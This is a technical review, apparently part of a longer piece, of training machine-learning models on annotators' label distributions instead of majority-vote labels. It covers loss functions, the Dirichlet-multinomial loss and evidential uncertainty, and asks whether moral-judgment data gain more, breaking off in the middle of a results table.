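# Training on annotator label distributions instead of majority-vote labels, and whether it helps more on moral data

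## Votes, majority labels and label distributions

Supervised machine learning fits a model to examples that people have labelled. Several annotators usually label each item, such as a text or an image, and they often disagree. Researchers commonly keep only the answer that most annotators chose, called the majority label (also "hard label" or "gold label"), and train and test the model as though that answer were true. The alternative is to train on the full distribution of the annotators' answers. Supporters of this approach expect it to produce models that predict better, or that at least reflect which items people disagree on. This expectation seems most natural for moral questions, where an outvoted annotator may have a considered view rather than have made a mistake. Whether the gain is larger for moral questions than for offensiveness, irony or emotion has to be tested, and the answer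 depends partly on what counts as moral data.

### Six votes on one tweet

In *SemEval-2023 Task 11*, Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues (2023) describe four datasets they assembled for a public competition on learning from disagreement. One holds 1,120 English tweets about immigration and Brexit. The same six people, three Muslim immigrants in the UK and a control group of three others, labelled every tweet for hate speech. Their votes on the tweet "It's an invasion of soldiers not a migration of refugees" were 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, where 1 means hate speech.

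A dataset can store these votes in several forms. The vote counts are (4, 2), with four votes for "not hate speech" and two for "hate speech". Dividing the counts by their total gives the soft label, (0.67, 0.33). The majority label is 0, which stands for "not hate speech".

Each step loses information. The counts no longer show who voted which way, which matters in this dataset because whenever the two groups split completely, the immigrants saw hate and the control group did not. The soft label also drops the number of votes. Forty votes against twenty would give the same shares as four against two, although the standard error of the 0.33 is about 0.19 with six votes and 0.06 with sixty. The majority label drops the minority votes, so in training this tweet looks the same as one that all six annotators thought harmless. When the votes tie, the majority label is arbitrary, and the competition's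 organisers assigned it at random.

Majority labels hide more disagreement in some datasets than in others. In the competition's set of conversations with chatbots, all annotators agreed on whether the user was being abusive in 86% of items. In a set of 10,753 tweets labelled for offensiveness, whose makers had picked tweets likely to divide people, all annotators agreed on 42%.

### Entropy, cross-entropy and KL divergence

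Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. If p(c) is the share of annotators who chose class c, the entropy is

H(p) = −Σ p(c) log p(c).

Entropy is zero when every annotator chose the same class and highest when the votes split evenly. With natural logarithms, the tweet's soft label has an entropy of 0.637, close to the two-class maximum of 0.693. Its majority label, treated as the distribution (1, 0), has an entropy of zero.

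Cross-entropy compares the votes with a model's predicted probabilities q:

H(p, q) = −Σ p(c) log q(c).

The same number can be calculated by averaging, over the individual votes, minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to each vote. If a model puts 0.9 on "not hate speech", each of the four votes that agree contributes 0.105 and each of the two that disagree contributes 2.303, for an average of 0.838. The minimum possible average is the entropy of the votes, 0.637, reached only when q = p. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the amount by which the average exceeds this minimum, here 0.838 − 0.637 = 0.201, and it is zero when the model's distribution matches the annotators'.

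| Model's probability of "not hate speech" | Cross-entropy with the soft label | KL divergence from the soft label | Cross-entropy with the majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.057 | 0.693 |
| 0.67 | 0.637 | 0.000 | 0.405 |
| 0.90 | 0.838 | 0.201 | 0.105 |
| 0.99 | 1.542 | 0.905 | 0.010 |

The soft-label score is best when the model predicts 0.67 and gets increasingly worse as the model becomes more confident than that, while the majority-label score keeps improving as the model approaches certainty. Either column can be used as the training loss, and switching takes one line of code, as Sirotkina (2026) notes in *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder*, a study of how different audiences rate political images. The columns can also be used as test scores. Hard evaluation scores a model against majority labels, soft evaluation scores it against the annotators' distribution, and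 a model may do well on one and badly on the other.

### Why annotators disagree

A vote can be in the minority for different reasons. The annotator may have misread the text or clicked the wrong button. The text or the instructions may be unclear. Annotators may hold different values and so use different thresholds for applying a label. Or an annotator may be unsure and answer differently on different days.

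Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat each label as a measurement and split it into parts of this sort. They illustrate the parts with invented cases in which two annotators judge the same remarks twice for offensiveness. On "You're being ridiculous" one annotator answers "offensive" both times and the other "not offensive" both times, so they have different standards. On "Oh, that's just perfect" both change their answer between trials, because without context nobody can tell whether the remark is sarcastic. An annotator who considers sarcasm offensive but keeps missing it has a stable tendency to err, and one who departs from their own standard in a single trial has had a momentary lapse. In the full model, the label that annotator i gives item j on occasion t depends on

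- μ_j, the reading of the item that people share
- δ_ij, this annotator's lasting departure from that reading
- β_j, the item's ambiguity
- ρ_i, the annotator's general habits
- σ_ijt, the noise of the occasion.

A soft label combines votes cast for all these reasons. The two votes for "hate speech" on the Brexit tweet could have come from two people with a stricter standard, two who were undecided that day, or two who clicked the wrong option, and the label would be (0.67, 0.33) in each case. A model trained to match it learns annotators' mistakes as well as their considered views.

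Distinguishing the causes of disagreement requires further data, such as repeat labels or the annotators' reasons. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) collected both in *VariErr NLI* for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Their annotators explained each label and, at least a month later, judged all the explanations without being told who had written them. They did not reaffirm about one in nine of their own explanations, but much of the disagreement remained. Values do not play a part in every task. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) points out that researchers have not connected variation in labels for implicit discourse relations, the unstated logical links between sentences, to annotators' demographics. Misinterpretation, ambiguity and background knowledge are more likely causes there.

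### From one hidden truth to many valid answers

For a long time, the standard statistical treatment attributed all disagreement to error. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) deals with patient records, where observers make mistakes and nobody knows the patient's true response. The method assumes that a true response exists and that each observer has their own error rates. It alternates between estimating the true responses from the current error rates and estimating the error rates from those responses, until the estimates stop changing.

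The result is the probability that a label is correct, whereas a soft label is the share of annotators who chose it. Suppose each of the six annotators is right 80% of the time, and hate speech and harmless tweets are equally common. Four votes against two then make "not hate speech" 16 times as likely as "hate speech", a probability of 94%. With forty votes against twenty, the probability is practically 100%, while the soft label stays at 0.67. Which one a model should learn depends on whether there is a correct label for the annotators to find.

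In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) argued that most questions of interpretation have no single correct answer. They listed seven "myths" of annotation, including that every example has one correct reading and that disagreement is bad. Most of their examples came from medical text. When asked how a sentence related a contrast agent to a disease, some annotators chose "side effect" and others chose "cause", and both readings were reasonable. Their system still marked workers as low-quality if they regularly disagreed with the crowd and seldom agreed with anyone else. They also found that the distribution of answers stabilized only with at least 15 workers per sentence, while many datasets have three to six.

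In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019), Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether disagreement is only noise around one true answer. They showed each sentence pair to 50 raters, who used a sliding scale to rate how likely the second sentence was, given the first. If disagreement were only noise, they reasoned, a single bell curve should fit each pair's ratings. They fitted a single curve and a mixture of several curves to part of the ratings, then checked which better predicted the rest. Most of the 496 pairs left after filtering showed consensus around one answer, but about 20% had a substantial second cluster of answers. Giving raters a full paragraph of context instead of a sentence did not reduce disagreement, although Pavlick and Kwiatkowski call that experiment exploratory because longer texts are also more tiring to judge. They also found that a language model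 trained on single labels did not reproduce the human spread of answers, even where it got the majority answer right.

Perspectivism is a recommendation based on such findings. Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, distinguish a weak version, which gathers many opinions but still reduces them to one label, from a strong version, which keeps all the labels through training and testing. They apply it beyond matters of taste, citing agreement among pathologists grading ovarian cancer slides that was only modestly better than chance. The practical drawbacks they list are the need for more annotators, the need for methods that standard software does not supply, and the lack of a single answer key to test against. They also grant that some divergent labels come from error, inattention or negligence, and leave separating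 these from real differences to later research.

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, introduced the now widely used term "human label variation" for plausible differences between annotators, excluding errors such as attention slips. She prefers "variation" to "disagreement", which suggests that only one side can be right. She also observed that most papers proposing ways to learn from variation still scored their models against majority labels, and she called for soft measures as well. These include cross-entropy, KL divergence and entropy correlation, which measures whether a model is more uncertain on items where annotators disagree more. The assumption that human disagreement is technical noise persists, and Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) criticise the "ground truth" paradigm for it in their review of research published between 2020 and 2025.

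### The case for one label

Many applications need a single decision, such as whether a platform should remove a post, and similar cases should be treated alike. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) therefore distinguish descriptive annotation, which asks people for their own view, from prescriptive annotation, which asks them to apply a written policy. They argue that neither is better in general, but that a dataset whose makers never chose between them serves neither purpose well.

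They tested the difference on 200 tweets with three groups of 20 annotators, measuring agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees. Annotators who gave their personal view reached 0.20, and those with detailed guidelines reached 0.78. A control group with only a short definition of hate speech reached 0.15, so the detail of the guidelines produced the agreement.

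Aroyo and Welty would give the 0.78 little weight. They call it a myth that detailed guidelines help, because such guidelines can push annotators into choices the annotators do not think valid. This objection matters only if the aim is to learn what people think. If the aim is to enforce a policy, a vote that departs from the policy is a mistake, and there is no good reason to preserve it in a soft label.

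### How the field now sorts its methods

*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works, divides the methods into three families. Latent-truth models build on Dawid and Skene and infer one hidden label per item. Task-based models share most of their network across annotators but give each annotator a separate output. Embedding-based models represent each annotator by a learned list of numbers, which lets them handle thousands of annotators who each labelled only a few items.

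The survey also sorts methods by what they predict: a consensus label, each annotator's label, the label of a group, or the full distribution. Training on soft labels falls in the last category, which still has few methods, although newer work is moving towards it. Most methods model disagreement as coming from the annotators. Xu and Jurgens find far less work that models unclear texts, and even less on the effects of instructions and answer scales.

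### Three senses of moral data

Researchers could put three different questions to annotators about the Brexit tweet, and each would yield "moral" data in a different sense.

The question "Was it wrong to post this?" calls for a moral verdict, which is a judgment that someone acted wrongly or that one act is worse than another. "Does the tweet appeal to loyalty, or to purity?" calls for a moral-content label, which is a judgment that a text expresses a certain moral concern. People who applaud the tweet and people who find it vile could give the same answer. A morally loaded question, such as "Is this hate speech?", requires annotators to apply a category, and their values influence how they apply it. Xu and Jurgens cite evidence that annotators' moral values affect judgments of offensiveness more than their geographic or cultural background does.

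The distinction matters because the causes of disagreement probably differ. Two people can disagree about a moral-content label because they read the text differently, much as Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's raters did, but they can disagree about a verdict even when they agree on all the facts and on what the text means. Disagreement about hate speech falls somewhere between these, and guidelines can resolve much of it, as they did in Röttger's experiment. Guidelines could also resolve disagreement about verdicts by listing which acts to call wrong, but the labels would then record the verdicts of whoever wrote the list. If training on label distributions helps on hate-speech data, that is therefore weak evidence that it helps on moral verdicts.

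Röttger and colleagues take the terms "descriptive" and "prescriptive" partly from ethics, where descriptive ethics is the study of the moral judgments people make and prescriptive ethics is the study of how people ought to act. A soft label is descriptive in this sense. If two thirds of annotators call an act acceptable, the label records their judgments, and even a model that predicted it perfectly would not show whether the act is acceptable.

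## What each training target teaches a model, in theory

Researchers can train the same classifier on majority labels, soft labels, vote counts or single votes. These targets come from the same annotations, but they do not all lead a model to the same prediction. None of the loss functions depends on what the annotators were judging, so if moral data benefit more than other data from keeping the votes, the reason must be a property of the votes, such as how evenly people split or how many judged each item.

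### Soft labels

A classifier computes a score z(c), called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities: q(c) = exp(z(c)) / Σ exp(z(k)). Substituting this into the cross-entropy gives

H(p, q) = −Σ p(c) z(c) + log Σ exp(z(c)).

The derivative of the loss with respect to a class's score z(c) is q(c) − p(c), the model's probability for that class minus the share of annotators who chose it. To lower the loss, training raises the score when the model's probability is below the annotators' share and lowers it when the probability is above. The scores stop changing when q = p.

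Four of the six annotators labeled the Brexit tweet "not hate speech". Suppose a model gives that class a probability of 0.90. With the soft label, the derivative for the class is 0.90 − 0.67 = 0.23, so training lowers its score, but with the majority label the derivative is 0.90 − 1 = −0.10, so training raises it.

A model gives the same output to items it cannot tell apart, and the loss for such a group is lowest when that output is the average of the items' soft labels. If 90% of people say yes to half the items in a group and 30% say yes to the other half, the best single prediction is 60%, although no item has a 60/40 split.

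### Majority labels

A model trained on majority labels also learns an average, but its prediction overstates the majority's share. Suppose 60% of people would say yes to each item in a large group of similar items, and five annotators vote on each. The probability that at least three say yes is 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683. About 68% of the items therefore get the label "yes", and the model with the lowest loss predicts 0.68. With 101 annotators per item, it predicts about 0.98.

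| Share of people who say yes | 1 annotator | 3 annotators | 5 annotators | 11 annotators | 101 annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The output now depends on how many annotators the dataset's makers hired, which has nothing to do with how divided people are. It still estimates how likely a panel of that size is to say yes, which might be useful to a platform that settles its cases by panel vote. But anyone who wants to know what share of people would object needs a different number.

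*How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) works out the consequences for a simple model. Each item is a list of numerical features, and m annotators independently vote yes or no on it. The probability of a yes depends on a weighted sum of the features. The weight vector's direction determines which answer is more likely for each item, and its length determines how quickly the votes approach unanimity as items get further from the boundary between yes and no. A trained model needs only the right direction to classify correctly. To be calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match the share of annotators who vote each way, it also needs the right length.

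They compare logistic regression trained on every vote with logistic regression trained on majority labels, as the number of items grows. In the basic case, the features are normally distributed and the votes follow the logistic curve that the model assumes. Training on every vote then recovers both the direction and the length of the true weight vector, and the variance of the estimated direction falls in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of annotators per item. Training on majority labels also recovers the direction, but the estimated length grows in proportion to √m, and the variance of the direction falls only in proportion to 1/√m. For large m, quadrupling the number of annotators doubles the weights of the majority-trained model, which makes it more overconfident even though the probability of each vote is unchanged. The variance of its direction halves, whereas training on every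 vote would cut that variance to a quarter.

The rate is slower because an item helps locate the boundary only if its majority label could have gone either way. With m votes, this happens only when the share of yes votes is within about 1/√m of one half. In the basic case, only about one in √m items meets this condition.

Majority labels alone do not contain enough information to correct the overconfidence. A model that predicts 0.68 could have learned from one annotator per item in a population that splits 68/32, or from five annotators per item in a population that splits 60/40. Cheng and colleagues prove more generally that for any weights in the same direction and any number of annotators, some voting curve produces exactly the same distribution of majority labels. In their basic model, a modest number of items with individual votes should be enough to correct the overconfidence, because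 the weights already have the right direction and only their length needs adjusting.

### When majority labels hold up

Cheng and colleagues also find two conditions under which majority labels are competitive or better.

How well majority-vote training works depends partly on how many items are close to an even split. This is measured by an exponent β, where the proportion of items whose yes share is within ε of one half shrinks like ε to the power β. A small β means many items are nearly evenly split, and normally distributed features give β = 1. With m annotators, the variance of the direction learned from majority labels falls like m to the power −(1 − β/2). When β is near zero, this is almost as fast as the 1/m rate from training on every vote. When β is above 2, the variance increases with the number of annotators, because the majority labels become almost perfectly separable and logistic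 regression is unstable on separable data.

If moral verdicts split annotators more evenly than irony or emotion labels do, these results suggest that keeping all the votes improves classification accuracy less on moral data. The same reasoning doesn't apply to calibration, because the majority-trained weights are too long by a factor of order √m whatever the value of β.

The other condition is that the annotators' votes do not follow the logistic curve used in the model, perhaps because some annotators answer carelessly on easy items. The variance of the direction learned from every vote then stops falling as m increases, because the mismatch adds an error that extra votes do not remove. The majority-trained direction still improves at its slower rate of 1/√m, since it depends mainly on which side of one half the votes fall. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this may justify cleaning labels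 when the labelling process is hard to model. They also show that first estimating the voting curve, or each annotator's reliability, and then training on every vote restores the fast rate.

All these results assume that the annotators share one boundary. Annotators may differ in reliability, but on every item each is more likely than not to give the answer that the boundary implies. Under these assumptions, disagreement is noise around a common answer, much as in Dawid and Skene's method, and the majority is a good guide to that answer. The theory does not cover two groups who draw the boundary between right and wrong in different places. The robustness of majority labels is least relevant there, since there is no common boundary to recover.

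The paper's experiments have the same limit, because each image has a correct label. In the BlueBirds dataset, 39 crowd workers judged whether each of 108 photographs showed an indigo bunting or a blue grosbeak, two similar species. Cheng and colleagues reduced each photograph to 25 features and trained both kinds of model on labels from 1 to 35 annotators, repeating the experiment 100 times. Both kinds improved with more annotators, but training on every vote gave clearly lower classification error and better calibration.

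They repeated the test on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small images with about 50 votes on what each one shows. The two methods differed little on the full set, because annotators were unanimous on more than 80% of the images, and both methods use the same labels for those. On the 441 images with at most 90% agreement, training on every vote again did better. The theory predicts a wider gap on less noisy problems, but this experiment shows that the prediction can't hold for items on which all annotators agree.

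A third experiment used a neural network to generate artificial votes for the CIFAR-10 images. Training on every vote beat both majority labels and more refined ways of combining votes, including Dawid and Skene's. However, the artificial votes followed the model's assumptions exactly, so the test favoured the method that relies on them.

### Summed, averaged and sampled votes

Datasets often have more votes on some items than on others, so researchers must decide how much each item should count. Summing the loss over an item's N votes gives N × H(p, q), where H is cross-entropy, p is the item's soft label and q is the model's predicted distribution. Averaging over the votes gives H(p, q). For a single item, both are lowest at q = p, but summing gives an item with 1,000 votes 100 times the weight of an item with 10.

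Whether each item's votes are summed or averaged matters when a model has to give different items the same prediction. Suppose it cannot distinguish an item with 10 votes, half of them yes, from an item with 1,000 votes, 90% of them yes. With summed votes, the best prediction is 905/1,010, or 0.90. With averaged votes, it is 0.70. Summing is the natural choice if the votes are independent and the model can fit every item, because more votes give a more precise estimate of the yes share. Averaging is safer if the heavily voted items are unusual, as online posts that attract many votes may well be.

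*SCRUPLES* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2021) describes a dataset of moral judgments in which the issue arises. One part contains anecdotes from Reddit with readers' verdicts on who was in the wrong, and some anecdotes have thousands more votes than others. The other part contains pairs of actions, and five crowd workers judged which action in each pair was less ethical. Because every pair has five votes, the summed loss is five times the averaged loss, and the two have the same minimum.

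Another option, stochastic label sampling, keeps the loss but changes the label it receives. At the start of every epoch (a pass through the training data), each item gets one label drawn at random from its soft label. The Brexit tweet is therefore labeled "not hate speech" in about two epochs out of three and "hate speech" in the rest. *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) compares this method with soft labels. The loss for a sampled label y is −log q(y), and its average over the draws is the soft-label loss, H(p, q). The gradient for a single draw is q − e(y), where e(y) is a vector with 1 for the sampled class and 0 elsewhere. Its average is q − p, the same as with soft labels.

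The difference is that sampling adds randomness to individual steps. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh show that the covariance of the gradient across draws is Diag(p) − ppᵀ. The variance for class c is therefore p(c)(1 − p(c)), and the covariance between classes c and k is −p(c)p(k). For the Brexit tweet, the variance is 0.67 × 0.33 = 0.22. It is 0.25 for an even split and zero for a unanimous vote, so sampling adds the most noise on the items annotators disagree on most.

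They also test a variant called multipass, which goes through an item's actual votes in shuffled order, using each once before repeating any. Neither method changes the target, and on images with full vote distributions both performed about as well as soft labels. Redrawing is essential because a large network may memorise an item's label if it is drawn once and kept for the whole of training.

### Targets built from three to five votes

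The analysis so far assumes that the annotators' shares, p, are known exactly. In practice, they are estimated from three to five annotators who represent a larger population. If a share p of that population would say yes, the share who say yes among n independent annotators has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n).

The table shows the effect for items on which the population splits 60/40. The last column gives the average KL divergence between a model's prediction of exactly 60/40 and the n votes on each item.

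| Votes per item | Standard error of the share | Chance that all votes agree | KL divergence of a perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.28 | 28% | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 9% | 0.12 |
| 15 | 0.13 | under 0.1% | 0.03 |
| 50 | 0.07 | practically 0 | 0.01 |

With three votes per item, more than a quarter of these divisive items look unanimous, so small samples understate disagreement on average. They also add error to the test labels, so even a model that predicts the true label distribution will usually have a KL divergence above zero. A divergence of 0.12 may be what a perfect model gets on a dataset with five votes per item, but a poor result on one with 50. Comparisons between moral and non-moral datasets therefore have to allow for the number of votes.

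Sampling error in soft labels does less damage in training than in testing because it averages out over many similar items, leaving a mean close to the population's share. Cross-entropy is linear in the target, so this error does not change which prediction minimizes the expected loss. Majority labels are biased, however. With five votes per item, their mean for 60/40 items is 0.68, and collecting more items does not bring it back to 0.60.

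Majority labels are also further than soft labels from the true split on individual items. With five votes and a true share of 0.60, the typical (root-mean-square) error is 0.22 for the soft label and 0.47 for the majority label. The error for one randomly chosen vote is 0.49, so a majority of five is hardly better than a single vote for estimating how people divide.

This argument for soft labels depends on two conditions. The network must be too small to memorise its training data, because otherwise it will also fit the error in each label and the averaging will fail. The votes must come from a varied pool of annotators. The same six people labelled every tweet in the Brexit dataset, so a model trained on their soft labels learns the average opinion of those six, however many tweets they label.

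### The Dirichlet-multinomial loss

Lourie and colleagues point out that an output of 0.5 from an ordinary classifier is ambiguous. It can mean that people are certain to split evenly, or that they will all agree but the model cannot predict on which answer. They propose a different final layer meant to distinguish these cases.

The layer predicts a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over possible label distributions. It has one positive parameter per class, α(c) = exp(z(c)), where z(c) is the logit for class c. The mean prediction for class c is α(c)/A, where A is the sum of the parameters. This equals exp(z(c)) / Σ exp(z(k)), the softmax output. A, called the concentration, adds information about the spread around this mean. With two classes, the variance of the yes share is μ(1 − μ)/(A + 1), where μ is the mean. The share is therefore almost certainly close to the mean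 when A is large, but could be far from it when A is small.

To score this prediction against votes, imagine that nature draws a label distribution p from the Dirichlet and that N annotators then vote independently according to p. If Y(c) is the number of votes for class c, the probability of the observed counts is the multinomial probability averaged over all possible p:

P(Y | α) = [Γ(N + 1) Γ(A) / Γ(N + A)] × Π [Γ(Y(c) + α(c)) / (Γ(Y(c) + 1) Γ(α(c)))].

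Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-whole numbers, with Γ(n + 1) = n! for whole n. The loss is −log P(Y | α).

The formula printed in *SCRUPLES* has Γ(N) and Γ(Y(c)) instead of Γ(N + 1) and Γ(Y(c) + 1). It fails when a class has no votes, because Γ(0) is infinite. The Γ(N) and Γ(Y(c)) terms do not involve α, so they do not affect the gradient, and code that omits them trains the model correctly.

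One of the paper's own examples has a class with no votes. Five out of five workers thought it less ethical to ask a mother and grandmother in a library to quieten their toddler than to put parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. Suppose a model's mean prediction for this pair is 0.5. Under α = (1, 1), where every share is equally likely, the probability of five votes for the library is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 4/5 × 5/6 = 1/6.

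Each factor is the probability of the next vote given the earlier ones. The factors rise because every vote for the library is evidence that the pair is one-sided. Under α = (10, 10), the factors are 10/20, 11/21 and so on through 14/24, and their product is only 0.047. If the share is fixed at 0.5, earlier votes don't help predict later ones, and the probability is 1/32, or 0.031.

| Votes | α = (1, 1) | α = (10, 10) | Share fixed at 0.5 |
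|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 0.167 | 0.047 | 0.031 |
| 4–1 | 0.167 | 0.168 | 0.156 |
| 3–2 | 0.167 | 0.285 | 0.313 |

The ordinary soft-label loss is the same for all three columns because they have the same mean. The Dirichlet-multinomial loss favours a low concentration if items of this kind tend to get lopsided votes in unpredictable directions, and a high concentration if their votes tend to split. As the concentration A goes to infinity, this loss approaches the summed-vote loss, apart from terms that do not depend on the model.

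Lourie and colleagues note that the new loss gives heavily annotated items more weight, as summing votes does. With the new loss, though, this extra weight has a ceiling when A is finite. The share among N votes then has the same variance as the share among N(1 + A)/(N + A) independent votes with a known mean. At A = 2, an item with 10 votes is worth 2.5 independent votes and an item with 1,000 is worth just under 3.

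A model can learn the concentration only from items with at least two votes. With a single vote for class c, the formula reduces to α(c)/A, which is the softmax probability and doesn't change if every α is multiplied by 100. With two votes, the probability that both are yes is 0.33 when α is (1, 1) and 0.26 when α is (10, 10), so the data can be used to distinguish between them.

### Does the concentration measure a model's ignorance?

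Lourie and colleagues say that their layer separates a model's uncertainty from the controversy among people. Evidential deep learning methods often produce similar outputs. They train a network to predict a Dirichlet distribution and interpret a low total of its parameters as a sign of model uncertainty. Researchers have seriously criticized these methods, and some of the criticism also applies to Lourie and colleagues' layer.

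A standard evidential classifier differs from the *SCRUPLES* layer in several ways. *probly* (2026) describes one with parameters α = exp(h) + 1, where h is the network's output. It is trained on squared error plus a penalty based on KL divergence, and its measure of ignorance is the number of classes divided by the total α. Because each parameter is above 1, this classifier cannot represent a case where people will nearly all agree but the direction is uncertain. The *SCRUPLES* layer can do so with α = (0.1, 0.1), which gives an 83% probability that five votes will be unanimous, with either verdict equally likely.

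Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) give the most detailed criticism in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* They study training data with one label per item and ask whether the predicted spread matches how much a model's predictions would vary if it were retrained on fresh samples of data. They group the methods by where each one averages over possible distributions.

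Some methods average the probabilities first and then calculate the loss. With the logarithmic loss, this is exactly the Dirichlet-multinomial loss with one vote per item. Jürgens and colleagues prove that many different Dirichlet distributions achieve the same minimum for these methods, so the reported uncertainty is arbitrary. Other methods calculate the loss for each possible distribution and then average. A Dirichlet collapsed to a single point, which represents complete certainty, can minimize this average. A penalty term prevents the collapse, but its strength then determines the total reported uncertainty.

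Jürgens and colleagues confirmed this in simulations where the correct answer was known. Without a penalty, the parameters of the second kind of method were still growing after 15,000 epochs. The first kind gave very different parameters in repeated runs on the same data. They conclude that the numbers have no quantitative meaning, though they may still be useful for ranking items, for instance by how much the items differ from the training data. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) extends their analysis by deriving the exact distribution that the penalty leads to.

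*On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) suggests that the problem likely arises because these losses compare a distribution over distributions with a single outcome, skipping the distribution over outcomes in between. Several votes on the same item partly supply that missing distribution. In *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with X-rays for which a model gives a 50% chance that the patient needs a cast. Either every scan is ambiguous, or half clearly show a break that needs a cast and half clearly do not. With one doctor's opinion per scan, the data look the same in both cases. With two independent opinions per scan, the doctors disagree half the time in the first case and never in the second.

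The argument also applies to the group of items described earlier, half with a 90% yes share and half with 30%. The mean is 0.60, but two votes on the same item are both yes 45% of the time, compared with 36% if every item had a 60/40 split. A Dirichlet distribution with a mean of 0.60 and a concentration of 1.67 reproduces the 45%. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) proves more generally that a model that is calibrated in predicting pairs of independent answers to the same question also gives the right spread for its own error about the underlying probabilities.

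Ahdritz and colleagues show what the separated quantities then mean. Suppose that, among all items for which a model predicts a certain mixture of label distributions, the true distributions do form that mixture. Total uncertainty then splits into two parts:

H(mean of p) = mean of H(p) + mean of KL(p ‖ mean of p).

The first term on the right is the average disagreement on individual items. The second is the spread of the true distributions among items the model treats alike. For the group with shares of 90% and 30%, disagreement contributes 0.468 of the 0.673 total, and the model's failure to distinguish the two halves contributes the other 0.205.

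The claim in *SCRUPLES* is therefore defensible in a narrow sense. With several independent votes per item, the concentration can distinguish public disagreement from the model's inability to predict which way the public leans. It does not measure uncertainty caused by too little training data. If a model is trained on a thousand anecdotes about tipping and none about inheritance, no term in the loss lowers the concentration for inheritance. In the simulations by Jürgens and colleagues, evidential methods were especially inaccurate in regions without training data.

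A network that memorises its training items can also become overconfident under the Dirichlet-multinomial loss. For a single item, an average over possible label distributions can never give the observed votes a higher probability than the best single distribution does. A network that can fit each item separately therefore lowers its loss by raising the concentration without limit, until its output shows almost no uncertainty about shares estimated from five votes. The criticism of collapsing distributions thus applies to this loss as well, unless something prevents memorisation. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), a study of search-engine clicks, uses early stopping and a penalty on narrow distributions to prevent it, and defends evidential outputs as a useful heuristic. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) is stricter, and argues that evidential methods are unsuitable for measuring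 this kind of uncertainty properly.

Votes that influence one another would also distort the concentration. If forum users copy earlier commenters, lopsided results become more common, and training lowers the concentration to fit them. Lourie and colleagues counted only direct replies to each post, partly to make the votes more independent, but people who reply directly can still read the other replies.

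Held-out items with several votes allow a direct check of the predicted concentration. Among pairs of actions for which a model predicts α = (1, 1), one in six should receive a 5–0 vote and another one in six a 0–5 vote. The F1 and cross-entropy scores that Lourie and colleagues use to compare their models cannot provide this check because both depend only on the mean prediction.

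## Controlled comparisons on non-moral data

Researchers can test these predictions by training the same model on the same items and changing only the target. They have done this with photographs, handwritten digits, sentence pairs, texts rated for politeness and chatbot conversations rated for safety. None of these tasks involves a moral verdict, so the gains on them are a baseline that gains on moral data would have to exceed to show that label distributions help more there.

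### Photographs

Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, ran the experiment that much of the later work follows. They created CIFAR-10H, which Cheng and colleagues later used, by asking about 2,500 people to sort 10,000 small photographs into ten categories, and collected 511,400 judgments, about 51 per image. They then trained eight kinds of image-recognition network on the soft labels and, as a control, on the usual single labels.

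They tested the networks on new images from the same source and on ImageNet-Far, a set with looser examples of each category, such as an ibex for "deer" and a zebra for "horse". Soft labels raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on the same-source images and from 49.4% to 51.4% on ImageNet-Far, and reduced cross-entropy by 29% and 38% respectively. Both measures use a single correct answer per image, so soft labels helped even on the conventional test. The main difference was that networks trained on soft labels were far less confident when they were wrong, and only slightly less confident when right.

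Peterson and colleagues also tested whether other ways of softening labels work as well as using people's votes on each image. They took networks already trained on single labels, trained them further on different targets, and measured cross-entropy with people's votes on held-out images (lower is better). For one network, VGG, further training on single labels gave 0.54. Mixup, which blends pairs of images along with their labels, gave 0.47. Giving every image in a category the same soft label gave 0.42, and giving each image its own gave 0.34. So more than half of the improvement came from learning which categories people tend to confuse, and the rest required votes on the particular image.

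### Corrected labels or soft labels?

The control networks learned from the original CIFAR-10 labels, not from the majority of the new votes. The votes of fifty people may reveal that an original label was wrong, in which case a network trained on them benefits from the corrected label as well as from the distribution of votes. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) separated these two effects in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*.

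Annotators relabeled parts of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and Ambiguous-MNIST, whose makers used a generative network to blend two digits into one image. About six annotators labeled each image, answering "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten digits. The new majority label differed from the original on about 3% of the MNIST images and 33% of the ambiguous ones.

Pavlovic and colleagues then trained three small networks on the original labels, the new majority labels and the new soft labels. The table gives results for LeNet, the strongest of the three. Accuracy is measured against the new majority labels, and KL divergence against the new soft labels.

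| Test images | Accuracy gain from corrected labels (points) | Further gain from soft labels (points) | KL divergence, majority-trained | KL divergence, soft-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
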